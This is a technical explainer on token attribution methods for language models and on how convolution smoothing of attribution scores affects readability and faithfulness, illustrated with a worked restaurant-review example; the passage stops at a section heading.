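# Smoothing token-level attributions with convolution filters: readability and faithfulness to the model

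## Token attributions, faithfulness and readability

A token attribution divides a language model's output among the tokens in its input, which are the words or pieces of words that the model reads. Each token gets an attribution score, which is positive if the token raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The output can be any single number the model computes, such as a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" or the log-probability of one word in a chatbot's reply. Tools usually show the scores as coloured highlighting over the text. Developers use them to look for errors and biases, and users look at them when deciding whether to rely on an answer.

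Adjacent tokens often have very different scores, which makes the highlighting look speckled. Some tools therefore smooth the scores, either by replacing each one with a weighted average of the scores around it or by giving a whole sentence one score. Smoothing makes the highlighting look more even, but people may not read it more accurately, and it may no longer describe the model. These are separate questions, and both depend on what the original scores meant.

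Take a one-line restaurant review and a sentiment model, with scores invented for illustration:

| The | service | was | slow | but | the | food | was | not | bad | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.03 |

These scores add up to 0.10. An unsmoothed list like this is a raw map. Smoothing it would pull the large positive score of "not" and the large negative score of "bad" towards each other, and spread part of both onto neighbours with small scores, such as "was" and the full stop. With a wide enough average, a reader could no longer see that the two words push in opposite directions.

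### Three ways to compute the scores

$f(x)$ is the model's output on a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, and $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$. To score a token, a method needs a way to represent the input without it. The baseline, $x'$, stands in for what is missing and is often a mask token or a vector of zeros.

The cheapest family of methods uses gradients. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers $e_i$, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as that vector moves a little. Gradient times input multiplies the two, dimension by dimension, and adds up the products:

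$$\phi_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(x)$$

One backward pass through the network yields every token's score. The trouble is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although setting it back to 0 would wipe out the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

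$$\phi_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $e'$ holds the baseline embeddings, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. In the toy network, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets its full credit of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calls approximate the integral.

The method used to combine the scores for each embedding dimension into one score per token can change the results a great deal. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared two methods on text: the mean over dimensions and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). They tested whether a multilingual model's scores for an English sentence correlate with its scores for the matching words of a translation.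 For gradient times input, the correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the norm. However, a norm is never negative, so unlike the dot products above, it loses the sign. A map built from norms would show both "slow" and "not" as important without showing that one of them counts against the restaurant.

The second family removes a token and looks at what happens:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

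where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with token $i$ deleted or masked. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early application to words and phrases; it also looked for erasures that improved a model's decision, which helped to find words the model wrongly relied on. The method works the same way on today's models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes masking a token or span of a prompt and measuring the change in a target score, such as the log-probability of a generated token. The cost is one extra run of the model per token.

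Removing tokens one at a time goes wrong when a text repeats itself. If a review contains "awful" twice, deleting either one may barely move the output, because the other is still there, and both get a score near zero. Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the common standard for several attribution methods, deal with this by testing each token against many partial versions of the text:

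$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all tokens, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$ in a random ordering. A computer can evaluate all 2,048 partial versions of the eleven-token review, but a hundred-token paragraph has more than $10^{30}$, so practitioners sample random orders instead. For each order, they start from the baseline, add the tokens one by one, and credit each token with the change in output when it is added. They then average each token's credit over many orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

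### Completeness

Scores have the property of completeness if they add up to the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the review's scores are complete, the model's output on the sentence is 0.10 above its output on the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfy the equation by the fundamental theorem of calculus, apart from numerical approximation error. Shapley values satisfy it because adding the tokens in any order turns the baseline into the full text, so the changes in output at each step sum to the total difference. A sampler that uses separate orders for each token satisfies it only approximately. Gradient times input is complete only for linear models.

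Removal scores are generally not complete, and we can see why from a small example by Sarpong and Commey. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a removal score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1 above its baseline value. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input a score of one half.

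Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ and Shapley values split it equally, yet both attributions are complete. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that the highest-scored tokens are the ones the model needs most. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) zeroed out the highest-scored tokens in two text datasets for six language models and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Gradient times input, which is not complete, did better than integrated gradients in seven of the twelve model-dataset pairs, tied in two and did worse in three.

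### Faithfulness to stated interventions

The usual informal definition of a faithful explanation is that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. That is hard to check. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replace it with something testable: an attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. An intervention is a specific change, such as masking one token. Their first condition, agreement, requires for every intervention in the family that

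$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in output that one observes on making the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that the scores imply, worked out without running the model on the altered text. For additive scores, the class that Lundberg and Lee define, the implied change is just a sum: removing a set of tokens should lower the output by the total of their scores. On the review's raw map, masking "not" should cost 0.45. Masking it and finding out is the test.

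The second condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the interventions. A model trained without mask tokens may react more to the unfamiliar token than to the missing word. Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, trained its language model Steerling-8B to restore masked tokens, so this model has learned that a mask stands for missing text. Most language models are trained to predict the next token and have no token with that meaning. Applied strictly, validity would rule out nearly every removal experiment on them, including that of Liu and colleagues. Agreement can still be used on any model, provided one reports exactly how the tokens were removed.

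The way tokens are removed can change the measured faithfulness. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting tokens with replacing them with retrieved text. On Hindi, switching from deletion to replacement raised the faithfulness rate of GPT-2's attributions from 65.4% to 68.8%, but lowered that of Llama 3.1's to 35.1%, which the paper classes as "anti-faithful". Tests also differ in which tokens they can remove. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), the test on factual prompts removes any ordinary token, but the tests on reading comprehension and film reviews remove only tokens inside the supporting paragraph or the review, to keep the unfinished sentence just before the answer intact.

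A pass mark at $\xi$ is one way to use such measurements. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for degrees instead, since an explanation is an approximation and some input will always expose it. The infidelity measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) is a graded version of agreement. It averages the squared gap between implied and observed change:

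$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here, $I$ is a random perturbation of the input, and lower infidelity is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes the distribution of $I$ in the measure's notation, which is useful because a map's infidelity depends on that distribution.

### Faithful about sentences, unfaithful about tokens

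The implied effect of removing several tokens is the sum of their scores, so a test that removes whole sentences depends only on sentence totals. In the review, the scores in the clause "but the food was not bad." add up to 0.37. Swapping two of them, so that "not" gets 0.00 and "the" gets 0.45, leaves that total unchanged, so the altered map makes the same prediction about removing the clause. Its predictions about removing "not" or "the" each change by 0.45. If the raw map was accurate about the clause and both tokens, the altered map is still accurate about the clause but badly wrong about the two tokens. Any rearrangement that keeps the clause total would pass the same test, including one that gives every token in the clause an equal share.

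The mismatch can arise without anyone tampering with the scores. In the product example, scores of one half each are exact for removing both inputs (implied change 1, observed change 1) but off by one half for removing either. The removal scores of 1 and 1 are exact for single inputs but off by 1 for the pair. No choice of scores keeps every error below one third. For errors of at most $\xi$, single removals require each score to be at least $1 - \xi$ and the pair requires their sum to be at most $1 + \xi$, which is possible only if $\xi$ is at least one third. Where tokens work jointly, as "not" and "bad" presumably do, one list of scores cannot be accurate for every size of removal, so someone has to choose which size to prioritize.

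*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* makes the same point about its own measure. When the removed subsets are large, a good explanation captures the combined importance of the features in each subset, even if it misses the importance of individual features. Capturing individual importance requires small subsets. A tool that shows one score per sentence may therefore be faithful to the model, as long as readers don't interpret the score as describing individual words.

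There is some evidence from text that attributions behave differently at the sentence and word levels. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well one language model's attributions match another's. The median over pairs of models was 0.451 when sentences were removed and 0.168 when single words were removed. These figures measure agreement between models, not faithfulness to any one of them. The extra variation at word level could be noise or real differences in how the models use particular words. If the differences are real, a sentence-level map leaves out much of what is specific to the model under study.

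### Plausibility and readability

Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, depends on human judgment. It is the degree to which an attribution agrees with what people expect, and researchers usually measure it by comparing high-scored words with words that annotators have marked as relevant. A map that scored "slow" at +0.40 would be implausible. It might still be faithful if the model had learned an odd association from its training data, and a developer would then need to see that score more than any other.

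Jacovi and Goldberg describe a convincing but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees such an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's reasoning. They also explain why better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting did not show which tokens mattered. In Zaman and Belinkov's experiments, the methods that ranked best for plausibility were not the ones that ranked best for faithfulness.

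Readability is how easily and correctly a person can take in the highlighted text. Usage varies, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts being understandable as part of plausibility and warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. For smoothing, it helps to keep readability and plausibility separate. Two solid blocks of colour over the review, red on the first clause and green on the second, would be very easy to take in and would match what most people expect. But a reader would have to guess which single word raised the score most, while the raw map shows this clearly.

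Researchers can measure readability only by testing people, for instance by asking them to pick out the highest-scored words and counting their mistakes. The smoothness of the colours is no substitute for such a test. Human judges cannot measure faithfulness, however, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, if people already understood the model, they would not need the interpretation.

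## Why neighbouring tokens get very different scores

In the restaurant review, "not" scored 0.45 and the next word, "bad", scored −0.30. A jump like that can have four causes. The method may have estimated the scores from a random sample. It may measure something other than each token's effect. The two tokens may have acted jointly, so the method had to use some rule to divide the credit between them. Or the model may depend on one token much more than on its neighbour. Averaging neighbouring scores shrinks the jump in every case but does not always make the map more accurate.

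| Cause of the jump | Does more computation remove it? | Is averaging neighbours a sound remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Yes | Partly: it reduces noise but mixes in other tokens' scores |
| Artefact of the method | Rarely, unless the method changes too | No |
| Divided credit | No | Only if the window matches the tokens that act jointly |
| Real dependence on one token | No | No, it hides the dependence |

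### Sampling error

When Shapley values are estimated from a sample of random orders, chance can make two equally important tokens look unequal. In the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$, the exact scores are one half each. In each order, whichever input comes second gets 1 and the other gets 0. With ten random orders, about a third of runs give a split of 0.7 to 0.3 or more uneven. With a thousand orders, 95% of runs put both scores within about 0.03 of one half. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

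Averaging the two scores would also give one half each, because the sampled credits always add up to 1. Averaging works here only because the two inputs are interchangeable, and neighbouring words rarely are. If the errors of adjacent tokens are independent and equally large, a three-token average cuts the error variance to a third. Tripling the number of sampled orders cuts it by the same amount, without pulling the score of "not" towards those of "was" and "bad".

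Generated text adds noise of another kind. A chatbot usually draws each word at random from its predicted distribution, so the same partial prompt can produce different answers and different values of $v(S)$. *llmSHAP* (2025) analyses how this randomness breaks the Shapley axioms and proposes deterministic variants that restore them. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) works out the variance for whole documents rather than tokens. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of subset values, so if the subset values vary independently,

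$$\text{Var}(\phi_i) = \sum_S w_S^2\, \text{Var}\big(v(S)\big)$$

where $w_S$ is the weight of subset $S$ in the score. Each $\text{Var}(v(S))$ is itself a sum of two parts, one from writing the summary and one from grading it. Running every subset once would eliminate the error from sampling orders and leave this noise untouched. Repeating each run and averaging reduces it, and reading a log-probability directly from the model avoids it, since the model then generates no text.

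### Artefacts of the method

Gradient times input involves no sampling, but it can still be wrong about a token. If $\delta$ is the change to the input that removes the token, the true effect is

$$f(x) - f(x - \delta) = \delta \cdot \nabla f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the function curves. With a zero baseline, gradient times input is the first term alone. Where the curvature is strong for one token and weak for the next, the errors differ, and two tokens with equal effects get unequal scores. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) warns that language models, like the toy network with the flat stretch, can have zero gradients for tokens that matter, and adds second-order terms to the score for this reason.

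The size of the error depends heavily on the model. The best measurements concern attribution patching, which uses a gradient to predict the effect of swapping an activation inside the network, so they are about internal components and not input tokens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared such predictions with real swaps in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other, indistinguishable from zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the error to the curvature term. On a task of identifying a sentence's indirect object, it finds that the error is large for the language model Pythia-410M, while the linear estimate is already accurate for GPT-2. A commonly suspected cause was LayerNorm, the operation that rescales activations inside a transformer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*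 (2025) removed it from GPT-2 Small and found the gradient estimates hardly any better, so other nonlinearities are probably the cause.

Rerunning a gradient returns the same number. Integrated gradients evaluate the gradient at many points, which takes a lot of computation on current language models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500. The numerical error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, while Qwen converged more slowly and was given 1,000 steps. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty to its prompt, integrated from 128 different references. It used 512 points for most of them and 2,048 for five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations in the final calculation.

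It is unclear whether integrated gradients are worth the effort. *GrAInS* (2025) compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and found integrated gradients the most reliable for picking out influential tokens. Liu and colleagues got mixed results. With Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, removing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest cut the log-probability of the correct word by 0.69 on their combined measure, against 1.56 for gradient times input. With Gemma-3 4B on translation, integrated gradients did better, at 1.34 against 1.17. However, they used only 20 points per path, and if their Llama models behave like those in the step-count experiment, part of the shortfall may be numerical error.

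Taking more steps along the path can't fix a bad starting point, or baseline. Most language models have not learned any input that represents missing text, and Madsen and colleagues note that zero vectors and padding tokens do not fill that role. The path therefore starts at an input that has no particular meaning to the model, and the gradients near it may also be arbitrary. Choices like the baseline are one reason attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

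Averaging neighbouring scores does not correct any of this. If "slow" has a gradient of zero because the function is flat at that point, smoothing gives it part of the scores of "was" and "but", which are unrelated to how "slow" affected the output.

### Credit divided between tokens

Even exact scores can jump when tokens act jointly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rest of the review contributes independently of "not bad". Adding only "bad" lowers the output by 0.80, adding only "not" lowers it by 0.05, and adding both raises it by 0.15. Separate effects would have summed to −0.85, so the combination is worth 1.00 on top. Shapley values split that bonus equally:

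$$\phi_{\text{not}} = -0.05 + 0.50 = 0.45, \qquad \phi_{\text{bad}} = -0.80 + 0.50 = -0.30$$

These are the scores in the raw map. Removing one token at a time instead assigns the whole bonus to each, which gives 0.95 for "not" and 0.20 for "bad". So "bad" counts against the restaurant under one rule and in its favour under the other. Both rules use the same model and neither result has estimation error, so more computation would not resolve the disagreement.

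*SPEX* (2025) has a similar example, in which methods that score words singly give positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails" and miss that the sentiment comes from the combination. Listing combinations directly takes a lot of computation because a hundred-token text has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *SPEX* assumes that only a few interactions matter, which lets it handle about a thousand inputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) observes that when a language model uses a large combination, it usually also uses smaller combinations of the same inputs. *ProxySPEX* uses this pattern to cut the number of model runs tenfold, and it also finds influential inputs that single-token scores underrate.

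A two-token average over "not" and "bad" gives each 0.075. The total is still 0.15, which is exactly the effect of the pair, so averaging is defensible here if the reader knows that the colour applies to the whole phrase. But a filter slides along the text, so it also averages in tokens outside the phrase. A three-token window includes "was" when centred on "not" and the full stop when centred on "bad". If the negation is ten words before the adjective, a narrow window never covers both.

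Pieces of a single word are an easier case. A tokenizer might split "overpriced" into "over", "pr" and "iced", but someone reading about restaurants has no interest in a jump in score between "pr" and "iced". With Shapley values or integrated gradients, one can add up the scores of the pieces and show the total for the word. With removal scores, that total can be much too large, because deleting any one piece may destroy the meaning of the whole word, and each piece's score then includes the full effect of losing it, so it is better to delete the whole word at once.

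### Real dependence on one token

Some models really do rely on a few tokens and not on those beside them. The simplest case is a linear sentiment model that adds up a fixed weight for each word. It has no curvature or interactions, and computing its scores requires no sampling. If its weight is −0.40 for "slow" and 0.01 for "was", the map correctly shows a sharp spike at "slow".

The deletion experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that tall peaks often mark real dependence in large models too. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing the tokens with the highest gradient-times-input scores damaged the output more (1.28 on the combined measure) than removing the same number of random tokens (0.26). Both gradient methods beat random removal in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. These tests removed between 5% and 20% of the tokens at once, so they can't confirm that any one spike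 marks real dependence. To check a particular pair of neighbours, one can mask each separately and compare the changes in output, which takes two extra runs of the model.

When a spike reflects the model's behaviour, more computation makes it more certain, while smoothing it makes the map less faithful. So it matters whether a map's jaggedness comes mostly from estimation error or from the model.

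### Gradients and rapid variation

With gradient methods, jagged scores can come from tiny ripples in the function being differentiated. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(100x)$ is a straight line with a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01. But its slope is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which swings between 0 and 2. Two inputs at 0 and 0.031 have almost the same influence on the output over any sizeable distance, yet their gradients are about 2 and 0. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 keeps it between about 0.99 and 1.01 everywhere.

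Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, turn this into two theorems. They treat the model as a sum of waves of different frequencies $\omega$ and write the gradient, averaged over perturbed inputs $\tilde{x}$, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\tilde{x})}[\nabla f(\tilde{x})] = \int i 2\pi\omega\, \hat{f}(\omega)\, \hat{p}(\omega)\, d\omega$$

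Here $\hat{f}(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$ in the model, and $\hat{p}(\omega)$ is the corresponding strength in the distribution of perturbations. The factor $\omega$ appears because differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency. By one theorem, taking a gradient is therefore a high-pass filter, which amplifies rapid variation. By the other, perturbing the input is a low-pass filter, because $\hat{p}(\omega)$ fades to zero at high frequencies. Together they form a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies.

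The amount of noise determines which range of frequencies the scores favour. For squared gradients with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, each frequency gets the weight $\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. The weight peaks at $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the favoured frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two pixels contribute equally overall, one through a wave of frequency 1 and the other through a wave of frequency 2. Their scores are 1 and 4 with no noise, but about 0.45 and 0.17 with $\sigma = 0.1$. Neither order is the true one, so someone who tunes the noise until the map looks right is in effect choosing the ranking. As remedies, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a standard rule for choosing $\sigma$ and a method called SpectralLens, which averages over many noise levels.

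In these theorems, frequency describes how the output varies as one pixel's value changes, and is unrelated to distance across the image. Averaging over perturbed inputs is therefore a different operation from averaging over neighbouring positions, though both produce smoother maps.

### Graininess as a property of the network

If gradients amplify rapid variation, the variation must have been in the model to begin with. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, ask whether the grainy look of image maps is noise at all, and argue that it reflects sharp transitions in the network's own function. They measure graininess by expected frequency:

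$$\text{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\, d\omega$$

where $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the map $e$'s variation that occurs at frequency $\omega$, and frequency now does mean frequency across the image. A lower value means a smoother map.

Their second measure starts from the idea that a smoothed explanation is really the gradient of a different, smoother function $\tilde{f}$, which they call a surrogate. The explanation gap is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

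$$\text{gap} = \int \big\lVert \nabla \tilde{f}(x) - \nabla f(x) \big\rVert^2 \, dx$$

Since nobody usually has access to the surrogate, they approximate the gap by the absolute change in expected frequency, $|\text{EF}(\nabla f) - \text{EF}(e)|$.

The main experiment changes the network and keeps the attribution method fixed. Many image networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, x)$, which has a sharp corner at zero. SoftPlus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$, rounds off the corner, more so when $\beta$ is small. On several image datasets with ten random seeds each, expected frequency rose with $\beta$, towards the value for ReLU. The following results are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by $10^4$:

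| Image network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap for SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design with SoftPlus, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Smoothing the activation function nearly halved the graininess of plain gradients and left almost none for SmoothGrad to remove. This is good evidence that much of the graininess in the ReLU network came from the function it had learned. Integrated gradients also support this, since their expected frequency on the ReLU network was 0.396, so averaging along a path did not make the maps any smoother. However, when training ran to the end instead of stopping at a fixed accuracy, the smoother networks classified less accurately, which suggests that the sharp transitions helped with classification.

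The explanation gap is a weaker measure of faithfulness than its name suggests. Plain gradients have a gap of zero by definition, even where they poorly predict what happens when one removes part of the input. The approximation is weaker still, because the frequency spectrum ignores shifts. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues count this as an advantage, but if every score in a text moved one token to the right, with the last score wrapping round to the start, the spectrum would be unchanged and the map would credit the wrong words. The numbers in the table measure how much SmoothGrad changes the texture of a map, but not how well the map predicts the effect of an intervention, with or without smoothing.

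### From pixels to tokens

The theorem linking a grainy map to a sharp function assumes that neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated. Adjacent pixels usually show the same surface and have similar values, but adjacent tokens, such as "bad" and the full stop after it, can have unrelated embeddings and roles. According to the paper's appendix, when inputs are weakly correlated, as in tables of data, the spectrum of the gradient may fail to separate a sharp function from a smooth one. The linear sentiment model, for example, has a jagged map even though its function is as smooth as a function can be.

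Transformers also fit the theory badly. The same researchers trained two vision transformers that differed only in their activation. The expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, although the theory predicts a lower frequency for GELU because it is smoother. The researchers suggest that the architecture matters more than the activation. Language models are transformers too, and most of the large ones use smooth activations, so corners in the activation probably don't explain jagged token maps.

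The theorems in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* carry over better to text, because they concern each input's own value and assume nothing about its neighbours. Token embeddings are vectors of continuous numbers, and a gradient amplifies rapid variation along them just as it does along pixel values. Each token's score can then be erratic regardless of its neighbours' scores, which is enough to make a map jagged. But the proof about perturbations requires a distribution with a density, such as Gaussian noise, so it does not cover deleting or masking whole tokens, which produces a finite set of altered texts.

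Direct measurements on text are scarce. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that gradient noise can accumulate when a method attributes a long answer word by word, but they do not measure that noise separately. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, come closer to a direct measurement. They scored the tokens of ten sentences by how much attention each received in DistilBERT, a small language model, and checked whether adjacent tokens kept the same rank order when the model's weights changed. Across five fine-tuning runs on film-review sentiment, 14.5% of adjacent pairs were unstable, meaning that they swapped rank more than 10% of the time. The figure was the same when training was three times as long. Across ten copies of the model with random noise added to the weights,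 88% of pairs were unstable. "Not" and "bad" swapped 40% of the time in both experiments.

Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary. With five runs, one run that differs from the rest is enough to make a pair unstable, and attention is not the same as an attribution score. The result also measures differences between models, and each map could be right about its own model. They attribute the instability to overlapping information in neighbours such as "very" and "good", which means a trained model may rely on either one. They propose averaging each feature's score over many retrained models and reporting a tie where the models disagree. This never mixes one token's score with another's, but the average describes a typical model rather than the one a user is running.

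*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) measures noise in image attributions with less computation than standard stability tests. Those tests repeat the attribution on many altered inputs, so 100 images with 50 alterations each and 200 integration steps require a million passes through the network. The paper instead applies two image-noise estimators to the finished attribution map, and warns that a less noisy map is not necessarily a faithful one. The warning applies even more to text, where an estimator that counted every sharp difference between neighbouring tokens as noise would also count a correct spike at "slow".

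## How a convolution filter changes token scores

A convolution filter replaces each token's score with a weighted sum of the scores around it, using the same weights at every position. The list of weights is the kernel, and the number of tokens it covers is its width. If the kernel reaches $r$ tokens to either side, its width is $w = 2r + 1$, and the smoothed score of token $i$ is

$$\tilde{\phi}_i = \sum_{k=-r}^{r} h_k\, \phi_{i+k}, \qquad \sum_{k=-r}^{r} h_k = 1$$

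where $h_k$ is the weight on the token $k$ places away. The weights add up to 1 so that a stretch of equal scores keeps its level. The formula contains positions and raw scores but nothing about the model or the meaning of the words. A jump due to sampling error and a correct spike at "slow" therefore get the same treatment.

### Box, triangular and Gaussian kernels

A box kernel gives every token in the window the same weight, so the result is a plain moving average. At width 5, each weight is 0.20. A triangular kernel gives the centre the most weight and lets the rest fall off in a straight line: 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.22, 0.11. A Gaussian kernel follows the bell curve,

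$$h_k \propto e^{-k^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the spread. With $\sigma = 1$ and the tails cut off at width 5, the weights are about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. A larger $\sigma$ flattens the curve, and the kernel then needs a greater width to hold it.

No formula gives the right filter width. For image maps, *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) used a $\sigma$ of 30 pixels for recordings of human gaze and a wider 60 pixels for a model's attention, because the model's map started from only 20 to 25 points. In text, every token already has a score, so there are no gaps to fill, and the width has to be based on how many neighbouring tokens are thought to belong together.

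### The restaurant review, smoothed

The following table applies three kernels to the restaurant review, with zeros standing in for the missing neighbours at either end.

| Token | Raw | Box, width 3 | Triangular, width 3 | Box, width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| service | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.058 | −0.054 |
| was | 0.01 | −0.097 | −0.070 | −0.044 |
| slow | −0.40 | −0.113 | −0.185 | −0.048 |
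| but | 0.05 | −0.117 | −0.075 | −0.044 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.057 | 0.043 | −0.042 |
| food | 0.12 | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.128 |
| was | 0.02 | 0.197 | 0.153 | 0.058 |
| not | 0.45 | 0.057 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| bad | −0.30 | 0.060 | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| . | 0.03 | −0.090 | −0.060 | 0.036 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.120 |

With the width-3 box, the highest score moves from "not" to the "was" before it, which had a raw score of only 0.02. The smoothed score for "was" averages "food", "was" and "not", so it includes the large positive score of "not" but leaves out the negative score of "bad". The scores of "not" and "bad" partly cancel, giving smoothed scores of 0.057 and 0.060. After smoothing, "but" narrowly replaces "slow" as the most negative token (−0.117 versus −0.113), although the raw score of "but" was positive.

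With the triangular kernel of the same width (weights 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25), "slow" still has clearly the lowest score, at −0.185. "Not" still has the highest, but only narrowly, and the score for "bad" stays negative.

Widening the box to 5 gives "food" the highest score and "service" the lowest, so the model seems to have treated "food" as positive and "service" as negative. Most readers would find that sensible because it matches the review. But both words had small positive scores in the raw map, and "service" is negative only because "slow" is two places away. Smoothing has made the map more plausible by moving scores from nearby words onto these two.

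The filter also averages scores across clause boundaries. In the raw map, the scores from "but" to the full stop add up to 0.37. After the width-3 box filter they add up to 0.21, mostly because a third of the score of "slow" has moved onto "but". So even someone who reads the smoothed map one clause at a time gets the wrong total.

### The ends of the text

A window centred on the first or last token extends past the text, so the missing positions need values. Zero padding fills them with zeros, which is why the totals in the table differ from 0.10. With the width-3 box, each end token contributes a third of its score to two averages instead of three, so the total falls by $(0.02 + 0.03)/3 \approx 0.017$. At width 5 the total rises instead, because part of the negative score of "bad" is also lost.

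Another option is to average only the tokens that exist. The full stop's score is then −0.135, the mean of −0.30 and 0.03, which makes it the most negative token in the width-3 map even though the model and kernel are the same.

A third option is to mirror the text at its edges, so that the full stop's missing neighbour is a copy of the full stop. With any symmetric kernel, this keeps the total at exactly 0.10, because the weight a token loses past the edge is added back through its mirror image. Mirroring is therefore the natural choice for preserving completeness, but it preserves only the overall sum. The width-3 scores of "not" and "bad" are the same under all three kinds of padding and are still far from the raw values.

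Padding matters less in a long prompt, where few tokens are near the start or end. It matters more if a tool smooths each sentence separately, because padding is then applied at both ends of every sentence.

### Signed and absolute scores

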